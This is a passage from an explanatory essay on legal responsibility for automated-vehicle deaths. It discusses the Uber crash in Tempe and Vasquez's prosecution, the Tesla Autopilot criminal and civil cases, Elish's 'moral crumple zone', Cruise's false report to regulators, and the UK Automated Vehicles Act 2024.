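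Four nights after the crash, the police put an officer in dark clothes on Mill Avenue with a bicycle, and a second officer driving the test car saw her from 637 feet away. This was an easy test, because the driver was travelling at 5 mph and knew what to look for. But NTSB investigators found that the streetlights lit the road well enough for an operator to see Herzberg. The police concluded that the crash was "entirely avoidable", according to Insurance Journal's *No Criminal Liability for Uber in Fatal 2018 Arizona Self-Driving Car Crash* (2019).

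The operator's lawyers, Kratter and Morrison, found a flaw in the police calculations. The detective told the grand jury that an average person who saw Herzberg from 143 feet away could have stopped in time, and that he had allowed for slow reactions. The lawyers say he used a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, although his own report gave a normal range of 0.6 to 1.25 seconds. By his figures, a driver who took 1.25 seconds to react would have hit her at 12 mph.

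Even a driver who was slow to brake would probably have missed Herzberg, though not by much. Braking would have delayed the car by about half a second. At a normal walking pace, she would have covered more than two feet in that time, and the detective testified that she needed only another foot and a half to get past the car.

### Watching or listening

The lawyers' main claim was that the police were wrong about which phone their client was looking at. They did not deny that the show was playing or that she kept looking down. Their 2022 letter says that she was "merely listening to the show" through the car's Bluetooth, from her personal phone, and was not watching it or any other programme during the route. Her personal phone, in a gold case, was on the passenger seat. Her work phone, in a black case, was near her knee and did not have Hulu on it. They say she was looking at the work phone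 because Uber required operators to follow messages from headquarters on Slack, a workplace chat app.

The lawyers said anyone could check this from the phones and the video, which the police had held since 2018. They cited a company document showing that Uber allowed operators to listen to programmes. Smiling and laughing would be consistent with listening to a programme as well as watching one.

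However, the lawyers' account conflicts with what the operator first told the NTSB. She said her personal phone was in her purse, her work phone was on the passenger seat, and she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash. The tablet's data showed that she had not touched it in the 19 minutes before the crash. The lawyers also conceded that, as far as they knew, the police software could not recover Slack messages. They therefore had evidence of where each phone was, but apparently no record of any message she was reading when the car approached Herzberg.

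Prosecutors never publicly answered the claim in detail. Kratter and Morrison's letter quotes a passage from the state's written response in which prosecutors called it an "alternative account of the events" that the defendant could present at trial, and said they did not have to put every such theory to a grand jury. At a settlement conference, according to the same letter, one of them told the judge only that it was the "defense's position". The county attorney's office later told a reporter that the judge had already ruled on these issues, according to ABC15's *Defense claims woman falsely charged for Uber crash*. The judge had refused to send the case back to the grand jury, but that ruling did not decide what the defendant was watching.

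Whether the operator was watching television or reading work messages would have mattered a great deal to the case against Uber. Watching television for her own entertainment would have broken the company's rule, but if Uber required her to read those messages while she was alone in a moving test car, the company itself had told her to look away from the road. Her lawyers made this argument in court only in 2021, two years after Polk's letter, but Polk's office could have compared the two phones with the video.

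### Uber's part in the investigation

Kratter and Morrison also allege that the Tempe police "delegated much of the investigation to Uber". They say Uber's representatives, including its law enforcement liaison, came to the scene that night, and that the police considered the company's help essential because the technology was new and proprietary. The detective told the grand jury that he had met Uber's upper management but not its engineers. When ABC15 asked about the lawyers' allegations in 2022, Tempe police declined to comment, and prosecutors did not address this one in their statement.

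The allegation is overstated in places. The detective told the grand jury that Volvo's safety system could not run alongside Uber's. The lawyers call that inaccurate, but Volvo told the NTSB the same thing. The police got the streaming records from the streaming company and ran their own visibility and braking tests. The NTSB also depended on Uber for data, although it checked some of it against the car's Volvo modules.

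The evidence the police gathered independently was mostly about the operator. They seem to have relied largely on the managers whose decisions were in question to learn how Uber ATG had designed its system and why. If that is what reached Polk, even a thorough review of "all the evidence presented" could have missed evidence against the company.

### The sweat lodge prosecution

Polk's record does not support the explanation that, as a small county's prosecutor, she was unwilling to take on an unusual homicide case. According to *Sheila Polk Retired County Attorney (Yavapai County, Arizona)* (2023), a retirement profile in a prosecutors' journal, she had been lead prosecutor in the trial of James Arthur Ray, a self-help teacher, over the deaths of three followers in an overheated sweat lodge near Sedona. In 2011 a jury acquitted Ray of manslaughter but convicted him of three counts of negligent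 homicide, the offence most likely to fit Uber's conduct.

Polk knew how to prove negligent homicide against someone who ran a risky commercial activity, and had been willing to try. But Ray was an individual who led the ceremony himself. The hard parts of a case against Uber were finding a senior manager whose conduct counted as the company's and explaining why an employee's inattention did not excuse the employer, and Polk had to do neither in Ray's case.

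## Who should answer when an automated system kills

Polk's letter left Rafaela Vasquez as the only likely defendant. In September 2020 Maricopa County charged her with negligent homicide, and on 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment. Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) reported that the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. According to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an Arizona State Law Journal article, her felony conviction could become a misdemeanour if she completed probation.

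Endangerment in Arizona means recklessly exposing another person to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury. A prosecutor does not have to prove that the defendant caused a death, so the plea established that Vasquez had recklessly endangered someone, but not that she had killed Herzberg.

Vasquez waited more than five years for her case to end, but Uber's part was over far sooner. The company stopped testing the day after the crash, took more than 90 cars off Arizona's roads and settled with Herzberg's relatives within about ten days, on confidential terms.

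Uber had good reason to settle quickly. Morgan, in his blog post with McDermid and Porter, pointed out that an employer usually has to pay for harm an employee negligently causes at work, a rule called vicarious liability. Herzberg's relatives could therefore have won damages from Uber by proving that Vasquez was careless, without proving anything about the company's software or managers. In a prosecution, however, an ordinary employee's fault could not make Uber guilty of negligent homicide, so the more a jury blamed Vasquez, the easier the company would have been to defend.

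### The person in the driver's seat

Someone whose job is to supervise a machine should arguably answer for failing to supervise it. Vasquez had agreed to watch the road, Uber had trained her to do it, and in the last six seconds nobody else could have pressed the brake pedal. Police also believed she had chosen to watch a television show, which her lawyers denied. Such a choice would be easier to condemn than a lapse in attention. The argument also applies to everyone who takes such a job afterwards, because pedestrians depend on operators to take the work seriously whether or not the employer checks.

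Prosecutors in Los Angeles took a similar view of a motorist using Tesla's Autopilot, which can steer and keep its distance from other cars but requires the driver to supervise. On 29 December 2019, Kevin Aziz Riad's Model S left a freeway with Autopilot on, ran a red light at 74 mph and hit another car, killing Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez. The case was believed to be the first US felony prosecution of a driver using a partially automated system, according to The Star's *As a criminal case against a Tesla driver wraps up* (2023). Aziz Riad faced more than seven years in prison. He pleaded no contest to two counts of vehicular manslaughter with gross negligence, accepting a conviction without admitting guilt. He was sentenced to two years' probation, according to Autobody News' *Tesla Driver in Fatal Model S Crash in CA Gets Probation*.

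The criminal case ended in December 2023 with an order to pay a little over $23,000 in restitution. Fortune's *Tesla driver who killed 2 people while using autopilot must pay $23,000* (2023) reported that on the same day Tesla announced a recall of more than two million cars to fix a defective system for keeping drivers attentive while using Autopilot. Federal regulators had spent two years investigating crashes that happened with Autopilot on.

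Experts saw the charges as a warning to other drivers, and the charges may have worked that way. But convicting Aziz Riad did not improve Autopilot's driver monitoring. Bryant Walker Smith and others had urged Tesla for years to improve it and to limit Autopilot to freeways. Ford and General Motors already limited their systems mostly to freeways and used infrared cameras to check that drivers were watching. A freeway limit would probably have prevented the two deaths, as a lawyer for Alcazar Lopez's family argued, because the Tesla had already left the freeway when it ran the light. This does not excuse Aziz Riad, but it suggests that blaming the driver is a poor way to prevent future crashes.

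### The moral crumple zone

When blame stops at the operator, that person can become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone." A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argued that a person can similarly absorb the blame for a machine's failure, despite having had only limited control over it. This protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human being.

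One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the aircraft's computers handed control to two junior pilots who had mostly flown planes that pilots monitor more than steer. They stalled the plane and failed to recover. French investigators found a combination of causes, including poor feedback from the aircraft's systems and gaps in training. American headlines focused on the pilots, although Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors. US aviation rules likewise make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, however much of the flying the computer does.

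Elish saw the same pattern forming in Tempe. Television stations looped the video of Vasquez, the backup driver, looking down and then gasping, and coverage soon focused on her as the cause. Before the NTSB had published anything, the police chief said that Uber "would likely not be at fault" and that Vasquez could face charges.

The concept explains why suspicion fell on Vasquez so fast, but it is weaker as a defence of her. Elish was writing about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, and her definition requires that the person had limited control. Vasquez had a working brake pedal and, by the NTSB's calculation, would have had time to use it if she had been watching. The Air France pilots were trying to save their plane amid confusing alarms, whereas Vasquez was not watching the road, whichever phone she was looking at. Her control was limited in a different way, because she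 had not decided to work alone, to switch off the automatic braking or to do without an alert. She could deserve blame for her own part and still have been blamed for Uber's part as well.

Early impressions of the crash cannot fully explain who faced charges. Elish contrasts her main examples with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The technicians could not have known about the malfunction, and the accidents became public only after months of inquiry, when the manufacturer had already taken the blame. Maricopa's prosecutors also had plenty of time, as they charged Vasquez two and a half years after the crash and ten months after the NTSB had set out Uber's failings.

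McDermid and Porter base a similar worry on the ethical principle that "ought implies can", meaning that people have a duty to do only what they are able to do. They doubt that it is fair to make someone responsible for monitoring a machine if that person will probably be unable to do so. The drivers who never braked in Volvo's experiment held back because they did not want to "interfere with" the car. That failing is different from looking at a phone, and discipline might not correct it.

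But the principle excuses only what is impossible. Some of Volvo's drivers did brake promptly, and someone who cannot stay alert for a whole shift can still decide not to start a television show. The argument is more damaging to Uber. If managers know that many people will fail at a task and build their safety plan around it anyway, they are at fault for the plan. Uber's managers could also have put a second person in the car, which the operator could not do.

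McDermid and Porter add that if the operator were blameless, there might be a "responsibility gap", in which nobody has enough control over a system's actions to be responsible for the harm it does. They want lawmakers to check new rules for such gaps, and to minimise jobs in which a person is responsible for monitoring a machine, or at least require effective prompts.

But Tempe is a poor example of a responsibility gap in this sense. People at Uber controlled the system, and they used that control when they disabled the braking and removed the second operator. It was hard to attach criminal fault to any one senior person, a problem prosecutors had with large companies long before self-driving cars.

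### Prosecuting the company

If the company made the important decisions, there is an obvious case for prosecuting it. A company can budget for settlements, but a conviction is a public judgment that it did wrong, and the threat of one gives executives a reason to take warnings like Robbie Miller's email seriously. Condemnation also matters for its own sake when the victim, like Herzberg, never agreed to take part in a test.

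The usual reply is that the fines are too small to deter a large company. The later case of Cruise, a self-driving car company in San Francisco, partly supports this. On 2 October 2023 one of its driverless cars ran over a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. The car stopped, failed to detect her underneath it and then pulled over, dragging her more than 20 feet. She survived. Cruise's written report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, left out the dragging. Cruise gave NHTSA a video of the dragging the same day it filed the report, but never corrected the report.

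In November 2024 federal prosecutors charged Cruise with providing a false record to influence a federal investigation, a charge that concerned its report of the crash rather than the crash itself. Cruise entered a deferred prosecution agreement, which lets a defendant avoid trial by meeting set terms. It admitted the offence, agreed to a $500,000 fine and accepted three years of conditions, including a safety compliance programme and annual reports to prosecutors, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California).

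Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* noted that NHTSA had already fined the company $1.5 million, three times the criminal fine. California had also revoked its permit, and Cruise had temporarily stopped all operations. That was surely the heaviest penalty, and it did not require a criminal court. The prosecution did produce a public admission and three years of oversight, neither of which Arizona got from Uber.

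A more serious objection is that fear of prosecution makes companies secretive. Crash investigators rely on what companies tell them, and Uber told the NTSB a lot that made the company look bad, including how rarely supervisors checked the recordings of operators. A company expecting a homicide charge would probably have said less.

The Cruise case partly answers this objection. Cruise offered to cooperate after learning that the government was investigating, and prosecutors gave it credit for publishing its internal investigation, sharing some legally privileged documents and making witnesses available. The threat of prosecution can therefore bring out information as well as suppress it, at least when prosecutors reward candour. But it is easier to be candid about a misleading report that may bring a modest fine than about decisions that may have killed someone.

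The Tempe case provides little evidence about whether the threat of prosecution deters companies. Uber ATG tightened its supervision of operators in December 2018, while Polk was still deciding whether to charge the company. The prospect of a charge may have contributed, but so may bad publicity and the NTSB's investigation.

### What a civil trial can do

A civil suit has some clear advantages over a prosecution. The standard of proof is lower, damages go to the victims, and jurors can assign each party a share of the blame. A criminal jury can convict two defendants over the same death, but it cannot divide responsibility between them by percentage.

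In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami held Tesla partly responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash in *Benavides v. Tesla*. In April 2019, George McGee had driven his Model S through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph with Autopilot on, while bending down to look for a phone he had dropped. He hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. The jurors found Tesla 33 percent responsible, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). They awarded $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages.

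The Miami case closely resembles the Tempe one. In both, a driver who should have been watching the road was looking down, and the company had built a system that relied on the driver's attention. The Miami jury could hold both the driver and the company responsible. Its punitive award was 400 times Cruise's criminal fine, so it is hard to argue that only criminal law can condemn a company or cost it serious money.

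The award could still be overturned or reduced. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The appeal was pending in August 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026). In July the Chamber, a business lobby, urged the court to throw out the verdict, arguing in part that the law should not require manufacturers to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. Uber could have made a similar argument about a second operator. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reported that Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the judgment overturned or, failing that, the punitive damages cut to three times the compensation. The reduced punitive damages would be about $128 million, based on the compensation the jury awarded.

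The public heard the evidence in *Benavides* only because the case went to trial. Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026) reports that Tesla had rejected a $60 million settlement. Tesla has since settled other cases, including one over a driver who died in 2023 when his Model S hit a parked fire engine with Autopilot on. *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the terms are confidential and that the settlement spared Tesla a jury trial.

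The main weakness of leaving such deaths to civil law is that a family and a company can settle for reasons that suit them both, and neither has a duty to tell the public what went wrong. Families can hardly be blamed for taking the money. Uber settled about two months before the NTSB's preliminary report, so no civil court ever ordered it to give Herzberg's relatives its internal documents. The NTSB later published many of the important facts anyway, so secrecy is less of a problem where an independent agency investigates.

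One verdict may not change a company's behaviour either. Don Slavik, the lawyer for Alcazar Lopez's family, had little hope in 2023 that a big judgment in their case would make Tesla improve Autopilot. He thought the company might improve it "after they get hit enough times", but several people would have to be killed or injured before that happened.

### Making it a crime to hide the danger

A regulator can stop a dangerous system before it hurts anyone, but only if it knows how the system works. The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* creates a system of government authorisation for self-driving vehicles and uses criminal law to make companies disclose safety information. Under section 24, a company that holds or seeks authorisation commits an offence if it gives the government false or misleading safety information, or fails to provide safety information that the rules require. The company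 has a defence if it proves that it took all reasonable precautions. The maximum penalty is five years in prison, an unlimited fine or both.

Section 25 raises the maximum sentence to 14 years where someone dies or suffers serious injury. Prosecutors must show that accurate information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident, and that an incident of that kind then caused the harm. A senior manager who consents to or connives in the company's section 24 offence also commits it. So does the person the company has nominated as responsible for the information, unless they prove they took proper care.

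This avoids much of what made Uber hard to prosecute. Jurors would mainly have to decide whether the company had misled the government about a danger, not whether a one-second braking delay was a gross departure from reasonable care. Misleading the government is also closer to the charge that Cruise admitted.

The Act also addresses some of the worry about secrecy. Investigators can require people to answer questions, but prosecutors generally cannot use those answers in a criminal case against the person who gave them, except on charges of lying or withholding safety information. An engineer could therefore tell an investigator about a bad decision without supplying evidence for their own manslaughter trial, but could still be prosecuted for covering it up.

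These offences would probably not have covered the death in Tempe. The Act treats a car as travelling autonomously only if nobody is monitoring it with a view to intervening immediately, and that was Vasquez's job. Section 25 applies only when an authorised self-driving feature is in use, which would exclude a prototype like Uber's. A company applying for authorisation could commit the section 24 offence by lying about its tests, but not by honestly describing a poor safety plan, and the government would be responsible for rejecting that application. Arizona had not required a safety plan from Uber, so Uber had nothing to falsify.

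Once the government has authorised a vehicle, the Act moves responsibility away from the person inside. The authorised company is primarily responsible for how the vehicle drives while the self-driving feature is on (Wright, Argo and Machin, 2025, *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*). This goes some way towards what McDermid and Porter wanted, but it does not help people who are paid to monitor prototypes.

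Britain is bringing the Act into force in stages. Most of the part on permits for self-driving taxis and buses took effect on 15 May 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026). From 7 January 2027, companies marketing to British users may describe a vehicle with words such as "self-driving" and "driverless" only if the government has listed or authorised it as able to drive itself. As of 12 June 2026, the offences of withholding safety information were not in force and had no start date. The government plans to implement the whole Act in 2027, and the law firm CMS, in *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, expects this in the second half of the year.
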